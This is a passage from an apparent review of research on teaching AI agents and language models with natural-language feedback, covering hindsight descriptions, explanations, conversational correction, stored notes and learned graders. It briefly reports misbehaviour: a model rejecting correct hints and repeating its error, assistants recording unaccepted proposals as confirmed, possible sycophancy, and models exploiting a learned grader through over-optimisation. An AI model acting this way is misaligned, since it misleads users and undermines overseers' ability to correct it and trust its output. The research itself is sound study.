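1. The agent receives a request, such as "turn right, walk to the kitchen", and tries to carry it out.
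2. The teacher watches and describes the attempt: "turn right, walk to the bedroom".
3. The agent stores the description together with the actions it took. It does not store the original request.
4. It trains on all the stored pairs, so that it becomes more likely to take those actions when somebody gives it that description as a request.

The stored pair is a correct example even though the attempt failed, because walking to the bedroom is the right response to "walk to the bedroom". It also helps with the original request, because the agent can learn "turn right" and "walk to" from this attempt and "kitchen" from another, then combine them.

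The last step is the same as in imitation learning, except that the agent copies its own actions instead of an expert's. The teacher supplies the request that matches those actions.

The method still needs attempts that are worth describing. Let *e* be a route, *s* the starting point and *d* a request. By Bayes' rule,

P(*e* | *s*, *d*) ∝ P(*e* | *s*) × P(*d* | *e*).

The teacher's descriptions provide the last factor, but the agent does not know the one before it, which is how often requests from this starting point call for each route. For example, if half of all requests in a ten-room house are for the kitchen, an agent that visits rooms at random will still hear the kitchen described only once in ten attempts on average.

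ADEL therefore mixes two ways of acting. With probability λ, the agent ignores the request and follows an exploration policy, which produces plausible routes. Otherwise, it tries to follow the request. As it improves, it goes more often to the places people ask for, and the descriptions it receives become more like the requests.

The agent did best with both parts, succeeding at 32.0% of navigation requests with λ = 0.5. It succeeded at 29.4% with the exploration policy alone and never succeeded without that policy. The exploration policy is a form of prior knowledge. Its designers can write it as a program or train it on unlabelled routes, such as ones that avoid collisions and loops.

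Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a version of ADEL converges when each task takes a single action. After *t* rounds, its average estimate of how often each action is called for differs from the truth by at most

(1/σ) × √(2 ln|A| / *t*),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and σ measures how well the descriptions distinguish between them. Going from a thousand actions to a million raises this limit by a factor of only 1.4. If the teacher describes different actions in the same words, however, σ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

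The proof assumes unlimited descriptions in every round, so it doesn't establish how many would be enough. Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, found that in general the regret of any such learner must grow with the number of possible responses. They avoid this only by assuming that a few underlying factors determine which instructions fit which responses. A description therefore saves many attempts only if what the agent learns from one response, such as a route to the bedroom, also applies to others, such as a route to the kitchen.

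### Better than reward, but slower than imitation

Nguyen and colleagues tested ADEL on two tasks. In the navigation task, the agent saw panoramic photographs of homes and had to stop within three metres of the place described in the request. In the word-editing task, it had to change the letters of a word by writing a regular expression, a short piece of code that finds and replaces text. For example, "replace all n with c" turns "embolden" into "emboldec".

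The experiment compared three kinds of teacher. The imitation teacher gave the correct action for every situation the agent had got into. The reward teacher gave one score at the end of each attempt, based either on whether the agent succeeded or on how close it came. The third teacher gave one description of what the agent had done in each attempt, also at the end. All the agents started with random parameters. The table shows success rates on new requests and how many attempts the teacher had to respond to before the agent reached a target success rate.

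| Feedback | Navigation: success | Responses to reach 30% | Word editing: success | Responses to reach 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 45,000 | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 406,000 | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Reward for success only | 20.5% | never | 0% | never |
| Reward for closeness | 11.3% | never | 0% | never |

Descriptions beat reward, which did not bring the agents to either target even after more than a million responses. Imitation needed the fewest responses, by a factor of nine in navigation and about five in word editing. A demonstration shows the agent what it should have done at every step of its assigned task, whereas a description applies to whatever the agent did.

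But the imitation teacher has to be able to operate the agent, which in word editing means writing regular expressions. The teacher who gives descriptions only needs to see how words changed. One word may not be enough, because somebody who sees "embolden" become "emboldec" could describe the change as "replace n with c" or as "replace the last letter with c". The researchers therefore showed the teacher several words changed by the same expression. If "now" also becomes "cow", the second description is wrong.

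A navigation agent needs nine times as many descriptions as demonstrations, so descriptions save the teacher time only if a demonstration takes more than nine times as long as a description. This is plausible for somebody who would first have to learn regular expressions, but much less so for somebody who can steer a robot with a joystick.

The comparison with reward is uneven because the reward learners explored by following their own policies, while ADEL also had an exploration policy. Without its exploration policy, ADEL's success rate on the validation requests was 0.2% in word editing and 0% in navigation, where the better reward learner reached 22.4%. Descriptions beat reward only when the agent already had some information about what a sensible attempt looks like. A reward learner with the same information might also have done better, particularly in word editing, where the reward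 learners never learned to write valid expressions.

### The teacher was a program

The navigation teacher was a program, not a person. The researchers built it by training a language model on requests that people had written for known routes. If the agent came close to the correct route, the teacher returned one of the human-written requests for that route. Otherwise, the model wrote several candidate descriptions, and the teacher kept those from which a second model could reproduce a route similar to the agent's. Sometimes the teacher returned no description.

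The agent never saw a demonstration, but its navigation teacher was built using demonstrations. This is a reasonable way to simulate a person who already knows how to describe a route, but it means the experiment measures how the agent learns from a teacher that never tires and whose language is checked and fairly uniform.

At 20 seconds each, a human teacher would need about 2,250 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to supply 406,000 descriptions. People might also struggle to describe an agent's early attempts. Somebody who has watched a robot turn around twice in a hallway and stop at a wall may say "you got lost", but nobody would phrase a request that way. ADEL relies on descriptions being similar to requests, so such a remark would be of little use to it. It also cannot use a correction such as "No, the kitchen is the other door", which a person would probably rather give.

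### Describing failures to robots that also get reward

Vision-language models, which process images and text, can now write the descriptions. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, used one to help a robot arm learn from its failures. The robot had learned other tasks from demonstrations before practising a new one with reward.

The method builds on GRPO, a standard method that has the robot attempt the same request eight times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all eight fail, no attempt scores above the average and the robot learns nothing. In one such case, the robot was asked to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there instead. The vision-language model watches a failed attempt, writes the instruction that the attempt would have satisfied ("put the tape in the bowl") and scores all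 eight attempts against that instruction. The robot then trains on both these scores and the original ones.

In simulation, this method needed 6 rounds of training to match what reward alone achieved in about 30. For most of the tasks, that is 384 attempts instead of about 1,920. On a physical robot arm, success on the container task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for reward alone. The method depended on the content of the descriptions. In a simulated microwave-closing task, success fell from 94% to 0% when the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts.

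One comparison by Xu and colleagues reverses the order that Nguyen and colleagues found. They tested a method similar to ADEL, which imitates the relabelled attempts without using reward. After 20 rounds, it succeeded in 1.5% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for reward alone and 29.1% for reward and descriptions together.

Two differences between the experiments may explain this. The robots in the simulation could already do each task occasionally, so reward had some successes to reinforce, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' agents started from nothing. Twenty rounds also amount to roughly 1,300 attempts, while ADEL needed hundreds of thousands. Still, the result shows that replacing reward with descriptions does not always improve learning, and that an agent can gain more from having both.

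*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) adds descriptions of the agent's behavior to imitation instead. The agent explores a building while an expert program supplies the correct action at each step. A vision-language model then writes an instruction for the route the agent actually took, and the agent trains on that too. In buildings the agent had not seen, this raised one navigation system's success rate from 57.2% to 62.6%. On a second data set, with longer routes and instructions of about 120 words, the gain was only one percentage point.

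The method reduced the demonstrations needed only slightly, since the agent still needed 90% of the expert data to beat the original system's best result. Kim and colleagues limit the effect of errors in the descriptions by giving less weight to instructions that do not match what the agent saw. When they gave every instruction full weight, success fell to 58.6%.

In all these studies, words could help either because of what they mean or because they provide more feedback. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) separated these two effects in a simulated grid world. Its agents learned by imitating demonstrations, many containing mistakes, with feedback attached to individual actions. The same rules generated both sentences and numerical rewards, so both appeared about equally often. Agents given sentences handled new combinations of familiar tasks better than agents trained only on flawless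 demonstrations, but numerical rewards worked about as well as sentences.

This is evidence against verbal feedback being better in general, at least when somebody can score the intermediate steps. But more frequent feedback cannot explain why ADEL did better than the agents trained with reward, because both kinds of agent got one response per attempt.

### Learning to predict the explanation

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) kept the reward and gave the agent the additional task of predicting an explanation.

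Their agents had to find the odd one out among four objects. For example, one object is green and the other three are purple, while the shapes come in pairs (two pentagons and two triangles), as do the textures and sizes. An agent that looks at only three of the objects may see a single triangle and wrongly conclude that its shape makes it unique, so agents have to compare all four. An agent earns a reward of 1 for picking the right object and 0 otherwise.

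During training, a program produced two kinds of sentence. When the agent was next to an object, the program described its properties, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle". After the agent chose, the program explained the result, as in "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent had to predict these sentences and never received them as input. Its prediction errors changed the internal representation it also used to choose actions, so it did not need explanations during the test.

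The comparison agents trained on the same tasks and rewards but did not predict explanations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Task | Reward only | Reward and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out on a flat grid | 61.9% | 91.3% |
| Odd one out in a 3D room | 29.5% | 92.7% |
| Finding the relevant feature, easy | 24.0% | 96.9% |
| Finding the relevant feature, hard | 24.6% | 90.5% |

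On the flat grid, the agents trained on reward alone learned to spot an object in a unique position and partly learned to spot one with a unique colour, but they made almost no progress with shape and texture. When only position and colour could matter, these agents learned as quickly as those given explanations. The explanations helped with features that the agents would otherwise have ignored.

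The last two tasks in the table required the agent to experiment. In each episode, the reward depended on only one feature, and the agent had three trials to find out which. It had a magic wand that could change the colour, shape or texture of one object per trial. If it made an object unique in colour, picked it and got a reward, then colour was the relevant feature. In a fourth trial, worth ten times as much, it had to pick the object that was unique in the relevant feature. Agents trained on reward alone never learned to do this.

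### Breaking a tie that reward cannot break

Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows most clearly what an explanation can add. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent earned the same reward whether it followed the rule of picking the unique colour, the unique shape or the unique texture. However long it trained, the agent could not learn from reward alone which rule the researchers had in mind.

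In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which rule it had learned. Agents trained on reward alone favoured the easiest feature, choosing by colour 55.4% of the time, by shape 24.2% and by texture 15.4%. Agents given explanations about only one feature usually chose by that feature, 87.5% of the time for shape, 86.2% for texture and 95.5% for colour.

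To predict "Correct because it is uniquely triangular", an agent has to work out which object has a unique shape, and it can then easily use that result to choose. The explanations did not change the reward or rule out the other features, yet the agents adopted whichever feature the researchers had picked. A teacher with the wrong rule in mind would therefore probably pass it on just as effectively.

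Several control experiments indicate that it was the content of the sentences that helped the agents learn. Random explanations unrelated to the objects present did not help. Explanations that matched the objects but not what the agent had just done led to slower learning in the basic task and no learning in the experiments with the wand. Having the agents reconstruct the whole image, which contains far more information than a sentence, was not enough either. Giving agents the explanations as input did not help, possibly because an agent can easily ignore an input.

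These results do not show how many lessons an explanation saves, because both groups of agents trained for the same length of time. The agents also started with no knowledge of language, so they needed many repetitions of similar sentences, where a person might need only one. A program gave the explanations automatically, but a human teacher could not comment every time an agent walked up to an object. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people could annotate recordings of past attempts instead, though they did not test this.

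They also expect that other kinds of predictions could work as well as sentences, as long as they draw attention to the right features. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents predict a text about their own situation, including where they are, what the goal is, whether the last action helped and what they are carrying. Only 24 of the text's 90 words and symbols ever change, so the task resembles filling in a form.

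Nasir and colleagues compared these agents, which predicted the text, with otherwise identical ones that did not, on 60 tasks in a grid world. Both kinds did well when the goal object was already there. When the agent had to make the object before reaching it or picking it up, the agents that predicted the text did better on every task. Both kinds failed on the hardest tasks, which required lining up objects to make new ones.

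Sentences about the task itself helped most in the odd-one-out experiments, but not here. In one task that the researchers examined closely, agents that predicted only the goal and the next subgoal did poorly, while agents that predicted only their position and last action did about as well as those that predicted everything. Tracking its position seems to have helped the agent more than naming its goals. The simulator supplied the exact coordinates at every step, which a person watching the agent could hardly do.

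## Language models corrected in conversation: what the words add beyond another try

Unlike the agents in the odd-one-out experiments, a pretrained language model has already learned what "triangle" and "unique" mean, along with many other concepts a teacher might mention. If words teach efficiently because of the learner's prior knowledge, such a model should benefit from the first correction it reads.

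The benefit of correcting a language model in conversation is easy to overestimate, because the model sometimes solves a problem on its second attempt even without useful feedback. Its answers are partly random, and it can do more reasoning each time it answers. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much improvement comes from retrying alone.

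### Ten attempts with and without a teacher

In each trial, one model (the student) tries to solve a problem, and a program checks its answer. If the answer is wrong, a second model (the teacher) reads the attempt and explains the most important mistake without giving the answer. The student can make up to ten attempts. Thirteen open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS families served as both student and teacher, in every combination.

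In the control condition, the student was only asked to revise its solution. Since a trial ends as soon as an answer is right, this request implies that the last answer was wrong. The control is therefore close to learning from a right-or-wrong reward. The table shows the gain in the students' average accuracy, in percentage points, between the first and tenth attempts.

| Task | Retries alone | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best teacher |
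|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 (grid puzzles) | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

Retries alone produced 43% to 56% of the gain that students made with their best teacher, so crediting the whole gain to feedback would overstate its effect about twofold. When a model wrote its own feedback, it gained only 1.5 to 6 points more than it did from retrying alone.

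The last column is somewhat too favourable to the teachers, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. On Codeforces and ARC-AGI1, the teacher also saw a report on which tests the program had failed or how the grid differed from the correct one, so some of the gain may come from the report rather than the teacher's own diagnosis.

### Correcting a rule

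Linguini and ARC-AGI1 come closest to testing whether the student can learn a new concept. In mathematics and programming, the student often knows the right method but makes a mistake in applying it. In a Linguini puzzle, the student must work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. ARC-AGI1 uses the same kind of coloured-grid puzzle that people described to one another in Acquaviva and colleagues' study, and each puzzle has its own rule.

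Cupiał and colleagues print one exchange in which a model learned such a rule from a correction. The student, the largest Gemma model, correctly described the solution as four copies of a shape arranged in a cross, but it wrongly described two of the copies as mirror images. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, replied that the left copy was the original and the others were rotations of it by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The student solved the puzzle on its next attempt.

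A shape can have eight orientations (four rotations, each with a mirror image), so four copies have 8^4 = 4,096 possible combinations of orientations. Being told only "wrong" rules out one combination, while the teacher's description identifies the right one. But the examples in the puzzle already showed the right combination, so the correction saved the student a search without supplying any missing information.

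The students did not learn most of the rules. They solved about 4% of the Linguini puzzles on their first attempt and 22% after ten attempts with their best teacher, partly because the teachers had to work out the rules too. In a separate test with four Gemma models, giving the teacher the right answer raised the students' final accuracy from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC-AGI1. A check of the mathematics and Linguini conversations found that at most 5% of the teachers' messages gave away the solution.

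### Why the student matters more than the teacher

The choice of student explained roughly 80% to 96% of the variation in gains across student-teacher pairs, while the choice of teacher explained 1% to 13%. With its best teacher, the smallest Llama model gained 0.8 points on ARC-AGI1, while the largest Qwen model gained 63.3. A student has to understand the correction, keep the parts of its solution that were right and rework the rest. A weak model can fail at any of these steps, however good the correction is.

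These percentages exaggerate how much students differ in their use of feedback, because the gains include what each student would have achieved by retrying alone, which depends only on the student. For a given student, final accuracy with the best and worst teachers differed by an average of 9 to 16 points, depending on the task.

Using feedback well is also a different ability from solving problems well. In mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B started at 54.7% and reached 69.7% with its best teacher, while the largest Gemma model started at 41.8% and reached 72.9%. Good solvers were not always good teachers either. When Cupiał and colleagues compared two teachers of the same student, the teacher that was worse at the task got better results in about 30% to 41% of cases.

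### When a model ignores a good explanation

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can solve problems when their teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, is given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The students were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models. Each student had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a filter removed the final answer from the teacher's feedback.

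For the Llama models, Jiang and colleagues also compared giving explanations with saying only that the answer was wrong. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME mathematics competition and 96.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When told only that its answer was wrong, it reached about 46.6% and 85.9%. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the difference there is eight problems.

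Even so, every model fell short of the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. The best models ended 15 to 25 points below this level on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Another language model sorted the Claude models' remaining errors on four of the tests, and human annotators agreed with it on 96% of a sample. In 63% to 100% of the errors, depending on the test and the model, the feedback was clear and correct but the student did not use it.

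Some of these failures are basic. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though a student that crosses off each rejected option must answer a four-option question correctly by its fourth attempt. Forcing a model to avoid its earlier answers helped, but it still fell short.

The models did worst when a new rule conflicted with what they already knew. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers after feedback. But when asked to multiply ordinary-looking numbers by the rules of hexadecimal (base-16) arithmetic, no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts. The explanations for this task were poorer, but the models did not reach even the accuracy those explanations made possible. Prior knowledge helps a model understand a correction, but here it may also have interfered with learning the new rule.

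Jiang and colleagues could not find out why models resist feedback. A model's confidence in its first answer did not predict resistance, and neither did its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also kept failing on different questions.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this experiment. Cupiał and colleagues found that open models from 2026 still used feedback poorly, but they did not test closed models. The strongest models of late 2026 may well use corrections better.

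### Training a model to take correction

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, found that GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models also left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds of feedback. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly assumed that the solution to an equation becomes small at large distances. When the teacher pointed this out, the model argued that there was no error and repeated its answer. It gave the same answer again after a second, more detailed hint.

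The researchers treated using corrections as a skill a model can practise. They turned ordinary mathematics problems into conversations between two copies of the same model. The copy acting as teacher saw the solution, so it could give useful hints without being a stronger model. The student received a reward of 1 if it solved the problem within the permitted number of turns and 0 otherwise, which trained the model to make better use of the teacher's hints.

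In their tests of existing models, Klissarov and colleagues checked for leaked answers by searching the teacher's messages for the solution and having a language model review them. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases, far too few to explain the differences between models.

After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard mathematics problems. Although Flash had practised only on mathematics, its accuracy with a teacher also rose from 20.5% to 23.6% on ARC-AGI, from 33.3% to 37.0% on Codeforces and from 42% to 56% on Linguini. Training on the same kind of problem without conversations left average accuracy on these three tasks unchanged, so extra practice in mathematics does not explain the gains. Two-thirds of the combined gain came from Linguini, the task that most depends on learning new rules.

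The trained model also did better on most of ten tasks that had no teacher. It solved 87.5% of mazes, for example, up from 75%, but it became slightly worse at editing code. The higher scores don't show that the model had learned to understand the teacher, because a model that had only stopped repeating its mistakes would also score higher. A comparison with unguided retries, like the one Cupiał and colleagues made, would help to separate the two explanations.

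In a further experiment, the model also learned to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution. It could then comment on its own attempts, and it did better with its own comments than with those of a teacher who knew the answer. Lampinen and colleagues' agents had also benefited from predicting explanations, but Cupiał and colleagues' untrained models gained little from their own feedback.

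Klissarov and colleagues warn that a model trained to accept corrections might become too ready to agree with people who are wrong. All the teachers in their training knew the right answer, but real users often do not.

### What users' complaints are worth

Chatbot users often correct the model, usually in a few words and without knowing the full answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether such corrections help. They took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations, excluding matters of taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. A model then revised each criticized response twice, once with the feedback and once without it.

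Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and in 89% with it. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 26% to 53%. As in Cupiał and colleagues' experiment, the comparison accounts for what a model can achieve by trying again.

The figures for real conversations are rough. Another model judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint, and it agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model that saw the complaint had also seen what its revision would be judged on.

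A second experiment is more reliable, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers took good responses and planted one error in each, such as an instruction to import the wrong software library. Because they knew what the error was, they could vary how much detail about it the feedback included. The table shows how often the models corrected the error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
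| None, only a request to improve the response | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Something is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| What is wrong and how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, about a third of the benefit of a full correction came from learning that there was an error, and the rest came from the content of the correction. The small model gained most from being told how to fix the error, which it often could not work out itself.

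This study may also explain why some earlier work found user feedback unhelpful. Researchers often use a language model to choose the better of two responses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested one such judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge chose that revision in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written both responses, and in 54% when Qwen3-8B had. It tended to choose improvements in style over corrections of content, so it underrated the feedback's contribution.

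### Where a correction can be kept

All these experiments measure whether a model can fix the response it has just given. A waiter explaining brandy glasses to the robot also wants it to remember the explanation the next day. A correction can be stored in three places.

The simplest place to keep a correction is the model's context, where it takes effect immediately but disappears when the conversation ends. A program can also save the correction as a note in an external memory and put the note back into the context when it seems relevant. This leaves the model itself unchanged, and people can read, edit or delete the notes. Further training can instead build the correction into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The correction then needs no space in the context, but it is hard to inspect or undo, and the training may affect unrelated behaviour.

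Klissarov and colleagues improved only the use of corrections within a conversation, and they describe turning them into lasting knowledge as an unsolved problem.

### A robot that reuses its corrections

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes programs that control a robot arm. If the robot fails, a person says what to change, for example "grasp the cup from the top". The model rewrites the program and saves the lesson as a short rule or a piece of code. It reads all its saved lessons before it writes the next program, so that corrections last.

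Six people taught the robot to place a cup upright on a table and then to place a box upright on a shelf. When the robot could use lessons saved from a participant's earlier session, it needed an average of 0.83 corrections per trial instead of 4.67. With no new corrections, it completed the box task for four of the six participants when it had the lessons from the cup task, and never completed it without saved lessons.

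The reduction in corrections is large, and it matters because each correction takes a person's time. But the study had only six participants, and the two tasks were similar. More lessons also seemed to help. The robot placed the box for all three people who had corrected it at least twice on the cup task, but for only one of the three who had corrected it once. If a grasp happened to work the first time, nobody explained how to do it, so the robot had no lesson to use later.

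Chen and colleagues also tested whether a human teacher was necessary. On eight other tasks, the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts after corrections from a human expert and in 38% after corrections written by a vision-language model. The expert could see, for instance, that the gripper had let go of an object too far above a surface, which is hard to tell from the camera images. People also knew things the images did not show, such as that a baseball slips if the gripper closes too fast.

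Lessons about physical tasks can go out of date. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) points out that replacing a tool may invalidate what a robot has learned about how much force to use, while the assembly order stays the same. A robot therefore has to store the circumstances of a correction along with the correction.

### Notes that make errors last

Stored notes can preserve mistakes as well as corrections. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal assistants for proposals the user had never accepted. The assistants recorded 86% to 100% of the proposals they stored as confirmed information. The notes could also lose the conditions attached to a proposal.

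Such an error is hard to remove afterwards. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), two agents still had about three-quarters of their saved claims in their notes after the user asked in two messages for changes to the notes. But failures on later tasks fell from 35.3% to 29.9% for one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% for the other. Asking for changes to the notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation.

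Whether a later correction works also depends on what information is kept when the conversation is summarized. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were led into an error and built on it for several turns, after which the conversation was compressed into a short note. The models were then told what was wrong, but not the right answer. If the note had lost the information needed to work out the answer, the models repeated the error, and stronger models did no better. When the note was written to preserve the original information, models recovered in 49% to 88% of cases if a weak model wrote it, and in all cases if a leading model did.

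### Training on what users say next

Changing the weights avoids the need for notes, but a correction such as "I said yes or no only" contains neither an example of the right answer nor a score to train on. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) solve this without training a separate reward model, by using the fact that a language model can often produce the answer it should have given once the complaint is in its input.

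Suppose the user asked for a yes or no and got a full sentence. The method goes through the original answer token by token and compares two probabilities: the one that the model gives the token *y* normally, and the one that it gives the same token if it has already seen the user's next message *o*. With *x* for the conversation up to that point, including the earlier part of the answer, the training signal is

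*A* = ln(P(*y* | *x*, *o*) / P(*y* | *x*)).

Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.4 to 0.1. Then *A* is ln 0.25, or −1.39, and training makes that word less likely even when nobody complains. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly trains a model to make its first attempt resemble the one it makes after feedback.

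Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations with about 50,000 follow-up messages. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on hard mathematics and coding questions. These gains are useful because companies often discard such data, but small for 50,000 messages. They are also gains in general behaviour, so they do not show that a model remembers any particular correction.

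### Corrections applied too widely

A model that retains a correction must also apply it only where it is relevant. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, give the example of a user who says, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that then stops using emojis in messages to the user's friends has learned what to avoid but not the category of emails to which the rule applies.

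Stephan and colleagues tested 100 such instructions on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The simplest method put the instruction into every prompt and told the model to follow it only where relevant. They compared this with several kinds of training, including their own method, C3PO, which works as follows:

1. GPT-4 invents requests to which the instruction applies, such as emails to the boss, and similar requests to which it does not. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
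2. The model answers all the requests. Where the instruction applies, it also revises its answer to follow it.
3. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers where the instruction applies and to keep its original answers everywhere else.

Like BabbleLabble, C3PO turns one sentence into many training examples. In the table, a score of 0 means the model's behaviour did not change. A good method has a high score in the first column and a low one in the second.

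| Method | Change where the instruction applies | Change where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

When the instruction was in its prompt, the model changed its behaviour almost as much where the instruction was irrelevant as where it was relevant. C3PO cut the unwanted change by 70% and kept most of the wanted change. Newer models are probably better at ignoring an irrelevant instruction, but the problem grows as users add more instructions. With C3PO, the user writes only one sentence. The method also needs almost 2,000 examples of where not to apply the instruction, but no person has to write them.

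More recently, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to determine how widely a correction applies before storing it. They have a model split each user's message into separate points and judge whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy each one. If so, as with a factual error or a length limit the user had set, the point changes the model's default behaviour. If only some good answers would satisfy it, as with a request for a kitchen analogy, a second set of weights learns when to apply it. The model learns nothing from the remaining points, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

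*COUNTERMEM* (2026) applies the same principle to stored notes. In its example, an agent searches a database for people aged "at least 18" but writes a condition that excludes 18-year-olds. After testing the corrected condition, the agent saves it with the requirement that the boundary value be included. The agent can use the note in a later search for people "at least 21", but should not use it in a search for people "above 18", because that search excludes the boundary value.

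## Written expert feedback against numerical scores in training language models

A short note can explain a rule about including a boundary value, but usually not a standard of quality, such as what makes a story good or a research plan sound. A model may need around 100,000 scored attempts to learn such a standard, which is more than any expert has time to read. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to use an expert's time more efficiently by collecting detailed written judgements on a small share of the attempts.

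A common way to save human effort is to have people judge some of a model's answers and train a second model, the grader, to predict those judgements. The first model then trains on the grader's scores, which are much cheaper than an expert's.

### What goes wrong with a learned score

A grader only approximates what people want. Training a model to score well with it improves the model's answers at first, but eventually the model produces answers that the grader overrates. The answers then get worse even though their scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

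Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large scoring model in place of human judges, so that they could look up the "true" score of any answer. They trained smaller graders on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers. In one experiment, they generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one that the small grader scored highest. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have drifted from what the model would normally write. The gain in true score was

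*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the grader. The gain is largest at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it has disappeared. Reinforcement learning followed a different formula with the same rise and fall. Graders trained on more comparisons gave better results, but the first 2,000 or so comparisons achieved very little.

More comparisons also bring diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the gain by only about 40%. Their theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing two stories reveals nothing about a third. A written criticism, such as "the ending contradicts the opening", could apply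 to many stories, but the paper did not study written feedback.

### Teaching the grader with critiques

Ye and Benton used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read an AI alignment research proposal and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each story or plan, then scored it from 0 to 100.

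The grader was a copy of the weaker model. In the most successful version of the method, training went as follows:

1. The expert judges a large batch of answers from the untrained model.
2. The grader trains to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.
3. The weaker model trains on the grader's scores for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert judges a batch of the model's new answers, the grader trains on these judgements too, and the model resumes training.

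Another version put the feedback in the grader's prompt instead of changing its weights, usually as a rubric (a list of criteria with scoring instructions). A strong model wrote each rubric from ten of the expert's judgements. In this version, the expert also checked 100 answers every 50 steps, and the researchers revised the rubric when quality clearly dropped.

To measure success, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's own scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The performance gap recovered is the share of this improvement that a cheaper method achieves:

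(score reached − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score).

For stories, recovering 80% of the gap therefore means gaining about 31 points. The table also shows how many times more expert judgements direct training needed than each method.

| How the grader learned | Stories: gap recovered | Fewer judgements | Plans: gap recovered | Fewer judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
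| No expert feedback | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Rubric in the prompt | up to 35% | 50 times | about 35% | 30 times |
| Training on fewer judgements | about 80% | up to 20 times | 100% | 10 times |
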